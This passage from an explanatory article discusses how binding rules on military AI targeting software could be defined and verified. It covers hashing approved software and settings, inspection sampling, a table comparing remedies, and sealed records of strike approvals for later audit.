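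The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and dozens of governments endorsed it. Its commitments on testing, training and oversight cover military AI in general, explicitly including decision-support software that only advises. The declaration is voluntary, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

Extending binding rules to targeting software would require defining which programs count. Almost every headquarters uses software to sort reports, and a rule that covered every map and spreadsheet would be impossible to enforce. A narrower rule could apply to programs that propose a person or object for attack, or rank such proposals. It would cover MSS and Lavender but not a program that only displays tracks.

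### How anyone could check

Arms control inspectors have usually measured physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no equivalent test exists for AI systems, because experts cannot yet examine a model and agree on what harm it might do.

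Inspecting a sample of drones would run into the same difficulty. If 1% of a large fleet ran forbidden software, inspectors who examined 100 drones at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one drone running it. But the army could load the software onto every drone the day after the inspectors left.

Inspectors can detect such a change with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Altering even one character of the file almost certainly produces a different code. Inspectors could record the hash of the approved software and compare it with the hash of the software on a drone recovered months later. A match would show that the two files were identical, but not whether other drones carried the same software.

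The hash would also have to include the settings. Otherwise someone could loosen the threshold for an alert by editing a settings file, without changing the program. Drones in combat also need constant retraining, so a rule that froze their software would make them less accurate over time. But allowing unlimited updates would make the original inspection nearly worthless.

The main remedies differ in how well outsiders could check them.

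| Remedy | What it would reach | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that select people as targets | The weapon | Examine recovered hardware and code | The same hardware can run permitted software |
| Limits on area, duration and type of target | The weapon | Compare flight records with the limits | Operators can change settings before a flight |
| Sealed records of recommendations and approvals | Targeting software and people | Audit the records after a strike | The owner may refuse to release them |
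| Repeated tests with unfamiliar cases | Targeting software | Let independent testers choose the cases | Results may not hold in a new place |
| Limits in a supplier's contract | One company's product | Give the supplier access to usage records | Secrecy, or a change of supplier |
| Channel for reporting incidents | The response to a mistake | See whether officials use it | Does not prevent the mistake |

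Sealed records would extend checks to the part of the kill chain that weapons rules miss. When an officer approved a strike, the software could send a hash of the review record to an independent office, which would learn nothing about the target. If the strike killed civilians, investigators could obtain the full record and use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it since the approval. They would still need other evidence that the record was complete and that the officer had read it.

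Rival governments are unlikely to open such records to each other, because the records would reveal sensors and tactics. A country could require its own armed forces to keep them much sooner. Its inspectors and legislators may already have the legal right to see classified files, and they could set the rules for every targeting program the armed forces use. They would also have to enforce their access. The Pentagon has investigated the Minab strike but still has not released the report, so a requirement to keep records would need a deadline for handing them over.
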